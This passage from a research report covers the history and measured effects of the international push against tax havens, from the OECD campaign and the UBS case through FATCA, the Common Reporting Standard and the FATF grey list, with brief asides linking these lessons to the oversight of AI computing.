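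Kudrle explains the finding by arguing that investments in havens were easy to disguise and hard to detect. But savers in most havens also had very little to react to, because so few agreements to exchange information were in place yet. The finding therefore does not show that exchanging information fails.

### Argument or interest?

Kudrle's account of the campaign is subtitled *From Bombshell to Damp Squib*. Sharman's *Havens in a Storm* (2006) calls the result a qualified victory for the havens and attributes it to reputation and argument. In Sullivan's summary, the havens confined the dispute to argument, where size matters less, and found allies who shared their views. The OECD cannot tax or fine anyone, so it depends on being seen as fair, which made the charge of hypocrisy serious. Sharman's view also fits the wording of the OECD's 2001 report, which gave concern for a level playing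 field as the reason for delaying sanctions.

Kudrle pays more attention to the large states, arguing that European governments started the campaign to protect their revenue and that much of the change of direction came before the result of the 2000 US election was known. The tone of the June 2000 report supports this account, as the OECD was already promising not to dictate tax rates and offering havens a way off the list. But it did not drop its demand for substantial business activity until November 2001, six months after O'Neill withdrew American support. The havens had spent the previous year arguing against the OECD's terms. Five of them had made commitments in talks with the OECD, but the Barbados working group had reached no agreement.

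The only OECD demand to survive was the one the US Treasury wanted, for help in finding hidden accounts. Most members wanted that help too, but 21 of them ran special tax schemes of their own and had less reason to defend a rule against low-tax regimes. The havens objected to the whole project, so if arguments had decided the outcome, I would expect all of the demands to have been weakened.

Interests alone do not explain O'Neill's change of mind, however. The United States needed tax revenue as much in May 2001 as it had in February, and most of what happened in between was lobbying. The havens' case succeeded because American lobbyists presented it to a government whose support the OECD needed. When the financial crisis left large states short of money, they revived the campaign. In May 2009 the OECD removed Andorra, Liechtenstein and Monaco from its list, after they made commitments they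 had refused to make for seven years.

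## Ending bank secrecy: from treaties on request to automatic reporting, 2009 to 2026

In 2007 Bradley Birkenfeld, an American who had worked for the Swiss bank UBS in Geneva, began telling US investigators how its bankers served rich Americans. The bankers flew to the United States to find customers and helped them keep money in accounts that the customers left off their tax returns. In 2008 UBS admitted that it had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

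Swiss law forbade UBS to identify its American clients, but a criminal conviction could have destroyed the bank's large business in the United States. In February 2009 UBS agreed to pay $780 million to avoid prosecution, and the Swiss regulator let it hand over the names of a few hundred clients. That August the Swiss government agreed to supply details of about 4,450 accounts. This was formally an answer to a request under the tax treaty between the two countries, but the government agreed because Switzerland's largest bank was in danger.

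Few other governments had as much power over Swiss banks, but the financial crisis had left them with large deficits and they wanted the same information. The G20, a group of the largest rich and emerging economies, met in London in April 2009, declared the era of bank secrecy over and threatened havens with economic sanctions. The OECD listed 42 jurisdictions that had not put its standard on exchange of information into practice, and said that each had to sign at least 12 treaties to comply. Most of the 42 had already promised to adopt the standard, and the last four, Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay, did so within days.

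The havens had complained since 2000 that the OECD spared its own members, but this time the list included Switzerland, Luxembourg, Austria and Belgium. By the end of 2009 the world's havens had signed more than 300 treaties. In 2007 Sullivan had found only about 15 between OECD members and havens.

### What a request could catch

The new treaties still provided for exchange of information only on request, and a tax authority had to give a well-documented reason for suspecting the taxpayer it named. A French inspector who suspected that a dentist in Lyon had an account in Geneva would seldom know enough to send a request, because the best evidence, the bank statement, was in Geneva.

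*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) reports that the United States sent only 894 requests for information from 2006 to 2010 under more than 80 treaties, or about two per treaty per year. UBS alone had more than twenty undeclared American clients for every request. Supporters of exchange on request replied that even a small risk of detection might deter people, and that some exchange was better than none.

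Account holders could also move their money to another haven. Secret recordings from 2009 and 2010 captured Liliane Bettencourt, heiress to the L'Oréal cosmetics fortune, and her wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it home, and suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The recordings became a national scandal, and the money went back to France.

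### Where the deposits went

To find out whether other customers behaved this way, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The data showed how much residents of each country held in the banks of each of 13 havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. The figures are quarterly, from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011.

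The two economists related the logarithm of these deposits to a variable that equals 1 once the two places have a treaty and 0 before. They controlled for permanent features of each pair, such as distance or a common language, and for shocks that hit all pairs in the same quarter, such as the financial crisis. The coefficient on the treaty variable was −0.1156, which means that a treaty between France and Switzerland, for example, cut French deposits in Switzerland by about 11% compared with pairs that had no treaty.

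Some of the deposits in havens belong to companies that have nothing to fear from a treaty. If tax evaders own about half of the deposits, as the paper assumes, their deposits fell by about 22%. Evaders holding most of this money still did nothing. As a check, the economists ran the same test on deposits that banks hold with one another, which have no connection with personal tax evasion, and found no effect. They also found no effect when a haven changed its domestic law so that existing treaties covered bank data, although this had the same legal force as a new treaty. Depositors may have been reacting to the publicity around signing a treaty.

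Most of the money that moved went to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but havens that signed many treaties lost money to those that signed few. Deposits fell 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19 treaties that met the OECD standard, and rose 60% in Cyprus, which signed two. Each additional treaty that a country like France signed with one haven raised French deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with France.

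The threshold of 12 made this easier, because a haven could reach it without signing with the countries whose residents were hiding money there. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens. A treaty between the British Virgin Islands and Jersey counted towards the 12 for both, but helped no country that was losing tax. Linking each of the world's 52 havens to all its possible partners would have needed about 11,000 treaties.

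Some evaders might have left their money where it was and begun to declare it. Swiss figures allow a partial test, because EU residents with Swiss accounts could avoid a withholding tax by declaring their interest at home. In 2011 French residents earned 324 million Swiss francs in interest and declared 33 million, or about 10%. The declared share rose no faster in countries that had signed a treaty than in those that had not. These figures cover only one haven, and the paper does not rule out that evaders declared more of their money in others.

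The treaties may also have worked better than the 11% suggests. Nearly a quarter of haven deposits belonged on paper to owners in other havens, mostly shell companies. A treaty allows France to ask who is behind such a company, and these deposits fell sharply in havens that signed with countries like France. On plausible assumptions, French savers cut what they held in Switzerland through shell companies by 45%. But the data do not identify the real owners, so this is much less certain than the 11%.

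### Why one agreement beats many

In 2011, the economists May Elsayyad and Kai Konrad explained why signing up havens one at a time could fail. In their model, havens compete for the same hidden money, which keeps their fees low. When one haven agrees to cooperate, its customers go to the others, which can then charge more. The remaining havens therefore have more to lose by cooperating than before.

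Elsayyad and Konrad concluded that a single "big bang" agreement with all havens is cheaper than a sequence of agreements, and that a sequence may never be finished. Suppose ten equal havens each earn $10 million a year from hiding money, so $10 million a year would be enough to persuade any one of them to stop. If nine stop and all their customers move to the tenth, it earns at least $100 million a year, and more if it raises its fees. Large states would then need a bribe or threat at least ten times as large to close it. If all ten stop at once, each gives up only $10 million a year.

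The Isle of Man clause, which let havens wait until everyone had accepted the same terms, was close to the best approach in the model. But each haven would like to be the last one open, so a single agreement needs a way to stop any of them from staying out.

### FATCA and its 30% penalty

The United States used its own financial market to put pressure on foreign banks. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of March 2010 put a 30% tax on foreign banks that did not report their American customers. Anyone in the United States who pays such a bank certain kinds of income, such as interest and dividends, must withhold the tax.

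A Zurich bank that holds $1 billion of US bonds paying 4% would lose $12 million of its $40 million in annual interest if it did not report. The penalty applies even if the bank has only a few American customers, and it also covers income the bank collects for customers who are not American. Protecting a few tax evaders therefore costs the bank far more than it earns from them. The United States did not need every haven's government to agree in advance, because a bank could hardly stay out of the American market.

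Many countries' privacy laws still barred banks from sending customer data to a foreign tax office. Between 2012 and 2014 the United States negotiated agreements to get round these laws. In most countries, banks now report to their own government, which passes the data to the United States. The first reports arrived in 2015, and almost all foreign financial institutions have since agreed to take part. The United States promised to send some data back, though much less than it receives.

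Other governments now had a precedent. Britain soon made a similar arrangement with its own offshore territories, and in September 2013 the G20 backed automatic exchange as the new global standard. The OECD published the rules in July 2014 as the Common Reporting Standard (CRS).

### How the Common Reporting Standard works

Under the CRS, information about an account reaches the owner's tax office in four steps:

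1. A bank, insurer or investment firm works out where each customer is resident for tax.
2. If a company owns the account, the bank classifies the company. An active company earns most of its income from a business, such as consulting. A passive one earns mostly interest, dividends or rent, and the bank must then find its beneficial owners.
3. Once a year the bank sends its own tax authority the owner's details, the balance, the interest and dividends, and the proceeds of any sales.
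4. That authority forwards the report to the country where the owner lives.

Suppose a Danish investor owns a British Virgin Islands company with an account in Singapore. The company only holds investments, so the Singapore bank has to identify the Dane, and Singapore reports the account to Denmark as well as to the British Virgin Islands.

The first countries exchanged data in 2017, and Switzerland and most others joined in 2018. Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, counts 125 participating tax administrations in 2025, including all the large offshore centres. This system was much closer to Elsayyad and Konrad's single agreement than the treaties of 2009 had been. The United States is the main non-participant because it relies on FATCA instead.

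The CRS has no equivalent of the 30% penalty, so it depends on each haven to supervise its own banks, which some do much more strictly than others. In research that Parrinello summarises, strong enforcement in a haven increased the money that owners brought home by up to 73%, while weak enforcement produced no response.

### The fall in deposits

*Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) compared foreign deposits in Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Hong Kong and Macau with deposits in ordinary financial centres from late 2014 to late 2017. After a haven wrote the standard into law, its deposits fell by 14% relative to those in the ordinary centres. Deposits in the United States rose by about 9% relative to those elsewhere, which suggests that some money moved to the one large economy outside the system.

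Later work broadly supports the first result. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* that haven deposits fell by 12% to 35% across several studies. Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz (2023) found in *Automatic for the (tax) people* that households accounted for most of the fall and that some of them moved deposits to havens outside the system.

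Deposit figures also don't capture some of the reform's successes. A German who declares a Jersey account and leaves the money there has stopped evading tax, but Jersey's deposits stay the same. Researchers needed data on individual taxpayers to find such cases.

### What Danish taxpayers did

Denmark's tax agency gave researchers access to the data for *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026), which linked about 650,000 reports a year from foreign banks to the income, wealth and foreign bank transfers of the whole Danish population.

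They first looked for people who had brought money home, by comparing transfers people received from their own haven accounts with transfers from other people's haven accounts, such as wages and fees, which the reform gave nobody a reason to change. The two moved in parallel from 2005 to 2012. After the G20 endorsed the new standard in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by about 150% relative to the others, and more than half of the effect came from the richest 0.1%. Recipients' declared wealth rose by about one krone for each krone transferred, and their declared foreign wealth did not fall, so the money must have been hidden before.

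Other people kept their accounts abroad and started to declare them. The number of Danes who declared foreign financial income rose from about 15,000 in 2015 to almost 50,000 in 2020, mostly because of people with small accounts. To measure the remaining evasion, the tax agency audited 543 of the 3,655 people who had declared at least 5,000 kroner (about $800) less income than their banks had reported. It audited nearly all of the 100 largest cases and a random sample of the rest. The researchers estimated from these audits that 78% of the 3,655 had failed to declare income.

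They then compared the three responses with the amount Danes would have hidden in accounts in their own names without the reform, which they estimated at 30 billion kroner in 2019. Danes brought home 44% of this and newly declared another 20%. The bank reports made a further 12% visible to auditors, who corrected about a third of it. Altogether the reform closed about 70% of the gap. The statistical uncertainty in the responses gives a range of 56% to 95%, and the estimate of what people would have hidden is also uncertain.

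Some accounts never appeared in the reports. The researchers looked at Danes who had moved money to or from their own foreign accounts two years running, and so certainly had one. After allowing for reports that Denmark could not match to a taxpayer, they estimated that foreign banks had sent nothing for about 30% of these people, though the missing accounts held only 17% of the money. Even when a report arrived, Danes evaded tax on at least 16% of the income, compared with less than 1% when a Danish bank or employer reports. Denmark can punish a Danish bank for sending useless data but not a bank in Singapore, and Singapore gains no tax revenue by punishing its banks on Denmark's behalf.

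### Inside an Isle of Man bank

Companies held nearly half of the foreign wealth that banks reported to Denmark on behalf of households, and the researchers know less about this part. A hacker obtained much more detailed evidence about it from the Cayman National Bank in the Isle of Man, a small haven in the Irish Sea, and an activist group published the bank's internal files in 2019. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) uses the files to compare what the bank's clients owned with the reports that it had apparently prepared for foreign tax authorities.

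In 2018, banks were not responsible for reporting 81% of the wealth that belonged to residents of participating countries, because of a rule about investment entities. If a family puts its savings into a company and a professional manager runs the portfolio, the CRS can treat that company as a financial institution. The duty to report then passes from the bank to the company or its manager, who may be working for the family. In 2021 the Isle of Man had 11 banks but more than 9,000 financial institutions that reported under the CRS. Any scheme that required data centres to report who rents their computing power would have the same weakness if a customer could qualify as a data centre.

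The bank's reports covered only half of the remaining wealth. Another 32% was legally exempt. The largest exemption was for active companies based in the Isle of Man, which the bank did not have to report even if their owners lived in London. The bank could also ignore older company accounts of less than $250,000. As far as the two researchers could tell, the bank should have reported the other 18% and apparently did not. They note that the bank may have had information missing from the leak, or may have read unclear rules differently.

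These shares are based on less than $50 million at one small bank and leave out the investment entities, whose reports were not in the files. The CRS would have covered about 90% of the wealth that participating countries' residents held there if the entities reported everything, but only a small fraction if they reported little.

The files also show clients leaving before the reports began. Companies with owners in countries that had joined an exchange agreement were about 10% more likely than others to close their accounts after it was announced. Individuals tended to close theirs in the last three months before a reporting period started. The figures for 2018 therefore leave out some of the people who were most afraid of being reported.

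### Why the estimates are so far apart

The Danish result of about 70% and the Isle of Man result of 50% are closer than they look. The Danish figure covers accounts in people's own names, and the leaked bank reported nearly all of those. The missing reports were mainly for accounts held through companies. The Danish figure also counts money that people brought home as an effect of the reform, while the Isle of Man figure covers only money still in the bank. The Danish researchers found signs that money hidden behind companies had also responded to the reform, but could not measure the whole effect.

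Governments have made the worldwide figure hard to establish. For their 2025 report, Boas and colleagues asked 34 countries for simple totals, and 19 refused or did not reply. Totals can also be misleading because a bank sends one report for each owner of a joint account, so a couple with $1 million in Luxembourg can appear in the raw data as $2 million.

*Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, uses data from 26 countries that together received about 30% of the amount reported worldwide for 2022. For the countries with the most detailed figures, it estimates that the CRS covers between 38% and 93% of offshore financial wealth. The range is wide partly because nobody has counted that wealth directly, so the paper compares the reports with another estimate, and errors in either one change the result.

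None of this includes wealth that people have moved out of the system's scope. The CRS covers financial assets, so a saver who sells shares in Jersey and buys a flat in London no longer appears in the reports. According to research that Parrinello cites, about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into British property. Savers can also buy a second passport, sometimes for as little as $100,000, and use it to mislead a bank about where they live. By January 2026, 75 countries had promised to exchange data on crypto-assets and 50 on property.

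### Why poorer countries gain less

Denmark has a well-funded tax agency. *Does global financial transparency improve tax compliance in developing countries?* (Johannesen, Larsen and Riedel, 2026) studies a country without one, South Africa, whose residents had more than a million foreign accounts worth over $80 billion.

South Africans doubled the foreign financial income they declared on their tax returns, from about $200 million in 2015 to $400 million in 2017, as the first bank reports came in. Nearly all the increase came from people with large accounts. But the banks were reporting about $800 million a year, so about half of the income remained undeclared until at least 2020.

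The researchers think this was because evaders ran little risk. They compared people with similar incomes and foreign accounts, some of whom declared the accounts and some of whom did not. The tax office was only about one percentage point more likely to correct the returns of those who declared nothing, although the difference was close to five points for the largest accounts. Those who declared nothing were also about five points less likely to be audited. The tax office seems to have treated declared foreign income as a sign of complicated finances, so honest taxpayers attracted more attention. It also could not use much of the new data, because in 2019 it could match only about 60% of the reported balances to a taxpayer.

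South Africa at least receives the data. By 2022 more than 80% of high-income countries had adopted the CRS, compared with fewer than 20% of lower-middle-income countries and no low-income countries. Because the system is reciprocal, a government must be able to collect data from its own banks and send it securely before it receives any. Parrinello notes that some countries have also chosen not to share data with developing ones.

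This condition makes sense between Germany and Switzerland, which both have large banks and foreign customers. It makes much less sense for a poor country, where few foreigners hide money. If its government cannot meet the standard, it learns nothing about its richest residents' accounts abroad. Unlike the United States, it also has no financial market that foreign banks depend on.

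## The FATF grey list and what it does to listed countries, 2007 to 2026

Automatic exchange works because governments order their banks to report. FATF's current lists also work through banks, but for most listed countries FATF does not order banks to do anything. FATF began the current listing process in 2007, a few months after Myanmar left the first blacklist, and tightened it in 2009. Since February 2010 it has published two lists, a short blacklist and a longer grey list of countries that have agreed to fix named weaknesses. By October 2024 it had reviewed 137 countries and territories, publicly named 112 of them and removed 85 after they made reforms, according to FATF figures reproduced in *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's anti-laundering agency.

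### From a bad evaluation to the grey list

A country usually reaches the grey list through a poor mutual evaluation. The evaluators grade its laws against each of FATF's forty recommendations. They also grade eleven results that the laws should produce, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers and whether courts take criminals' money away. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, any one of the following triggers a review:

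- failing grades on at least 20 of the forty recommendations
- failing grades on at least three of six core recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorists' assets, customer identification, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions
- a "low" or "moderate" grade on at least nine of the eleven results, with at least two "low"
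- a "low" grade on at least six of the eleven results

The grades for results are the biggest change from the first blacklist. A government can now pass every law FATF wants and still fail if its police rarely investigate launderers or its courts rarely convict them. FATF can also open a review of a country that hasn't had a bad evaluation, for example if a FATF member nominates it.

The country then has a one-year observation period to improve. If FATF thinks the country has done too little, the two sides agree on an action plan, which the government must commit to at a senior level. The country's officials can argue their case in a meeting with one of four regional groups. The plenary, which meets each February, June and October, then puts the country on the grey list.

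To get off the list, a government must complete all or nearly all of its plan. FATF then sends experts to check that the reforms are in use and that the government has the will and the staff to keep them going. If the visit goes well, the next plenary removes the country. Syria and Yemen have been on the list since February 2010. FATF decided in June 2014 that both had carried out their plans, but they remain listed mainly because it has considered them too dangerous to visit.

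FATF started a new round of evaluations in late 2025. ACAMS's *FATF's new president discusses priorities, next round of evaluations* reports that FATF plans to finish in six years instead of ten. Each country now receives a dated list of the most important reforms. According to FATF's *Handout 5th Round Procedures*, countries normally report on their progress three years after the evaluation, but those whose results triggered a review report after one year.

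### What FATF asks banks to do

In its June 2026 statement, FATF (2026) encourages governments to take the weaknesses it lists in grey-listed countries into account when they judge risk, but it does not call for extra checks on customers from those countries. It adds that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers, and that governments should not disrupt humanitarian aid or the money migrants send home.

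The blacklist, which is stricter than the grey list, consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in late 2026. FATF wants banks everywhere to apply enhanced due diligence to all three, which means extra checks such as asking where a customer's money came from. It also calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea but not Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which carries a notice from the US Treasury's FinCEN.

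National law can be stricter than FATF requires. Until June 2026 British law also required enhanced due diligence on customers in grey-listed countries, although FATF had never asked for it. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that since 30 June the automatic requirement has covered only the blacklist. British firms must still make extra checks wherever they judge the risk to be high, and grey-listing is an obvious reason to do so.

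### The list after October 2026

The grey list had 22 jurisdictions in June 2026, after FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq and removed Algeria and Namibia. On 30 October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, which left 18.

| Year of listing | Still on the grey list |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Syria, Yemen |
| 2021 | Haiti, South Sudan |
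| 2023 | Cameroon, Vietnam |
| 2024 | Angola, Kenya, Lebanon, Venezuela |
| 2025 | Bolivia, British Virgin Islands, Laos, Nepal |
| 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kuwait, Papua New Guinea |

Vietnam is the grey-listed country closest to further FATF action. All the deadlines in its action plan expired in May 2025. The Taiwanese news site 品傳媒 (2026) reported in *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* that FATF will consider its next step if Vietnam shows no concrete improvement by February 2027. Myanmar also has until February 2027 to avoid countermeasures.

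The British Virgin Islands, listed in June 2025, is the only large offshore centre still on the list. FATF wants it to supervise company agents more closely, keep accurate records of who owns its companies, and prosecute more money launderers. The listing has not obviously hurt its main business of registering companies, since new registrations were still rising in the first quarter of 2026. But that is only one quarter of data, and registrations might have grown faster without the listing.

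### Monaco, June 2024 to October 2026

Monaco is a city-state on the French Riviera that charges most of its residents no income tax. In January 2023 MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe body that evaluates its members against FATF's standards, published a critical report on Monaco. The evaluators were worried by the low number of convictions for money laundering, and courts had confiscated criminals' money even less often (Tanti 2026, *Monaco exits FATF grey list*).

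The government set up a national committee in February 2023 to coordinate its response. That year it also replaced its financial intelligence agency with a new regulator that could supervise firms and penalise them. By June 2024 Monaco had passed nine new laws. FATF acknowledged the progress and put Monaco on the grey list on 28 June anyway, with an action plan that covered six weaknesses:

- a poor understanding of the risk that people launder the proceeds of foreign income tax fraud in Monaco
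- too few requests to other countries to trace and seize criminal assets
- weak penalties for firms that broke the rules on money laundering and company ownership
- a financial intelligence unit that was short of resources and received poor reports from firms
- slow courts and light sentences for launderers
- too little seizure of suspected criminal property

The item on tax fraud is new compared with the first blacklist. Monaco has little income tax to evade, so when a resident hides money, the unpaid tax is usually owed to another country. In 2012 FATF added serious tax crimes to the offences whose proceeds count as dirty money, which let it press havens on a subject it had once left to the OECD.

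Most of the plan concerned enforcing the law, and Monaco committed staff and money to it. In March 2025 it hired Bruno Dalles, a former head of France's financial intelligence unit, to run the regulator. Meanwhile, Monaco's businesses faced more questions about their transactions, more paperwork and difficulties with foreign banks. In June 2026 FATF decided that Monaco had substantially completed the plan. After the experts visited, FATF removed Monaco from the list on 30 October, 28 months after adding it. Giles Thomson, FATF's president, praised Monaco for seizing more suspected criminal property.

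Monaco created the committee and the regulator and passed the nine laws under threat of listing. The stronger enforcement that FATF wanted came after the listing. This suggests that the threat is enough to get laws passed, and that the listing itself adds pressure on prosecutors and courts. But Monaco was an easy case, because it is rich enough to hire the staff it needs and its economy depends too much on its financial centre for the government to ignore foreign banks. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which left the list on the same day, had needed four years.

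### Why banks react to the list

The political scientist Julia Morse has studied why governments fear a list that carries no sanctions. Her explanation starts with banks. Governments require them to know their customers, and fined them nearly $2 billion for failures in 2021. Banks must look harder at riskier customers, but the rules leave them to work out who those customers are. A customer's country is one of the main things they consider, so they need some way to tell risky countries from safe ones.

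FATF uses fixed thresholds, so its grey list looks credible, and a bank can enter it into a risk model as a yes or no. When a company in Nairobi pays a supplier in London, the London bank may rate the payment as riskier because Kenya is on the list. The bank then asks for more documents, and the money arrives late. Some banks stop dealing with a listed country altogether.

Banks in the listed country then find foreign business slower and more expensive, so they lobby their government to meet FATF's standards, even though banks seldom ask for more regulation. In the Philippines, companies that handle migrants' remittances lobbied too. Morse also thinks countries are harmed by association with others on the list, which can place a middle-income economy alongside Yemen.

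This explanation depends on regulators who already punish banks for handling dirty money. Banks have no comparable duty to watch for dangerous AI development, so a list of AI havens would not by itself start the same chain of reactions.

Morse's main evidence is the spread of laws against terrorist financing. In 2001, fewer than ten countries had made terrorist financing a crime. That September the UN Security Council ordered all states to do so. Many passed laws, but most of these had large gaps, and by 2009 only about twenty countries had strong ones. The FATF published the first of its new lists in February 2010, and some six years later more than a hundred countries had strong laws. More countries therefore adopted strong laws in the six years after a non-binding list appeared than in the eight years after a binding Security Council order.

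The timing fits the theory, but the G20 also began to press governments on money laundering in 2009, so listing may not be the only cause. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse tested the link statistically and found that listing led international banks to move resources away from listed states and significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing.

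Morse also describes individual cases. Foreign banks' lending to the Philippines barely changed when the country went onto the grey list, then dropped sharply when FATF threatened a more serious listing. Lending to Turkey fell too, but FATF was also threatening to suspend Turkey's membership, so the fall is weaker evidence of the list's effect. In both countries the most serious threat came some time after the first listing, which may help explain why studies that look only at the moment of listing sometimes find little effect.

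### Rival estimates of the cost

Researchers disagree about whether listed countries lose much money. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Kida and Paetzold, reports a large loss. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, which Lagarda and Verastegui wrote for the Inter-American Development Bank in 2026, reports a smaller one. Case-Ruchala and Nance found in 2021 that listing had no effect on portfolio investment, and they found no harm when they tested more kinds of finance in 2024. An older study by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramaki covers bank payments.

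| Study | Data | Change on listing |
|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues, 2016 | Monthly counts of payments between countries, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received |
| Morse, 2019 | Bank flows to 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Inflows down 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | Quarterly capital flows of 89 countries, 2000–2017 | Inflows down 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Balance-of-payments, banking and currency-market data | Inflows down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |
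| Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2024 | Bank liabilities, portfolio flows, direct investment, World Bank aid | No statistically significant change |

Kida and Paetzold also measured inflows against quarterly GDP, which makes the loss look larger than it would against annual GDP. A country with a GDP of $40 billion a year produces $10 billion a quarter. Their estimate implies that it would lose $760 million of inflows in a quarter, or 1.9% of a year's GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate implies a loss of $130 million to $260 million.

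Any such estimate has to separate the effect of the list from the reasons for being on it. FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors tend to avoid whether or not the countries are listed. Kida and Paetzold therefore considered many other influences on investors, such as US interest rates, a country's growth and its credit rating. They used a machine-learning method called lasso to drop the influences that added little to a prediction. After allowing for the rest, they found that direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9% and other flows, including bank loans, by 3.6%. These add up to 9.5%, more than the 7.6% estimated for the total, so the figures are rough.

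In Kida and Paetzold's raw data, inflows fall sharply around the listing and recover within a few quarters. They suggest that foreign investors overreact at first, when they don't know how local firms or other investors will cope. Outflows also fell by about 3% of GDP at the time of listing, which offset part of the loss.

Lagarda and Verastegui used two methods. In the first, they used a computer to predict both a country's inflows and its chance of being on the list from a large set of economic conditions. They then checked whether inflows fell short of the prediction when a country was on the list for reasons the conditions could not explain. This gave the range of 1.3% to 2.6%. In the second, they compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decision, and found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. But much of the data on capital flows is quarterly, so "just before"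 and "just after" can be months apart, and other things may have changed in between.

Lagarda and Verastegui also looked at countries that left the list and found that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows came back. A country that lost $200 million a quarter when FATF listed it would recover $80 million to $140 million a quarter. They think foreign banks are quicker to close accounts than to reopen them because re-establishing a relationship has a fixed cost. The problem is worst for small island states that have lost most of their correspondent banks.

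Collin, Cook and Soramaki studied banks' reactions most directly, using records from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment messages. As Kida and Paetzold summarise the results, the rest of the world sent 7% to 10% fewer payments to a country after its listing, but the number it sent out did not change consistently. Payments between two listed countries did not fall either, which is what one would expect if banks in unlisted countries were doing the extra checking. The study measures the number of payments, not their value, so it cannot show how much money the countries lost.

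### A rational myth?

Case-Ruchala and Nance began with the strongest evidence for Morse's theory, the fall in foreign bank lending to listed countries. They compiled a fuller record of listings and corrected a problem in the usual statistical method. Suppose FATF lists one country in 2012 and another in 2016. The usual method partly measures the second country's loss by comparing it with the first, which is already on the list. If lending to the first is still falling in 2016, the second's loss looks smaller than it is, and if lending to the first is recovering, the loss looks larger. After the correction, they found no significant link between listing and any of their four measures.

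They then asked why banks might ignore the list. A bank has to check its customers against dozens or even hundreds of lists, some of which contradict each other. It can also buy up-to-date risk profiles of individual customers from specialist companies. The bank learns much more from a profile of the company that wants to make a payment than from knowing that the company is in Kenya.

Governments still change their laws because they believe that listing will hurt. Case-Ruchala and Nance call this a "rational myth", a term from the sociology of organisations. FATF's procedure looks technical and rigorous, so people assume without checking that it has its intended effects. Morse agrees that the list changes laws, so the dispute is about whether governments are responding to real losses or to a belief in them.

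Both sides could be partly right, because the studies measure different things. Case-Ruchala and Nance treat the blacklist and the grey list as one process, while Lagarda and Verastegui study the grey list alone. Kida and Paetzold's data start in 2000, so their listings seem to include the first blacklist as well. The studies also treat timing differently. Investors can read a bad evaluation long before FATF acts on it, and Kida and Paetzold found that money left countries a few quarters before the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui deliberately leave out this early reaction and count only what happens around publication, so their figure is not the full cost of a bad evaluation.

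The results also depend on which countries are studied. Lagarda and Verastegui found the losses mainly in emerging and developing economies, and in those most open to trade and foreign capital. Many small havens do not publish the quarterly GDP figures that Kida and Paetzold needed, so their sample included neither Monaco nor the British Virgin Islands. These estimates therefore apply better to countries like Ghana than to the havens the first blacklist targeted.

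A modest effect fits most of this evidence. Capital flows vary so much from quarter to quarter that a loss of 1% or 2% of quarterly GDP could easily be statistically insignificant. A loss of 7.6%, as Kida and Paetzold estimate, should be much easier to detect, so the null results are stronger evidence against their estimate than against Lagarda and Verastegui's.

### What happens to the dirty money

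None of these studies measures money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results concern pressure on formal finance, and they do not claim that listing reduces crime. A 10% fall in payments to a listed country could consist entirely of legitimate wages, remittances and bill payments that became too slow or expensive to send. Professional launderers may find it easier than a small importer to send money through an unlisted country instead.

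A country's records of its foreign transactions never balance exactly, and economists treat the gap as a rough sign of money moving outside official channels. Kida and Paetzold found that this gap grew slightly around the time of listing. This suggests that some of the missing inflows moved into informal channels, where the authorities can see them less well, but the increase was too small to explain most of the fall in inflows.

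FATF's own grades do not settle the question either. If Monaco seizes more suspected criminal property, its police may be working harder, or more criminal property may be arriving. Telling these apart would require an independent estimate of how much dirty money there was to begin with, and nobody has a good one.

### Sparing the poorest countries

If listing costs poor countries money without clearly reducing laundering, it is hard to justify listing places where few foreigners would launder anything. In October 2024 FATF (2024) announced new criteria to relieve the pressure on them. FATF had been giving priority to countries with financial sectors worth $5 billion or more. Under the new rules, a country with a bad enough evaluation becomes a priority for review if it meets at least one of three conditions:

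- it is a FATF member
- the World Bank classes it as a high-income country, and it has more than two banks
- its financial sector is worth more than $10 billion, measured by broad money, which is roughly the cash and bank deposits in the country

FATF will prioritize a country on the United Nations' list of least developed countries only if it agrees that the country poses a significant risk. Even then, the country may get two years of observation instead of one. FATF expects the change could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists.

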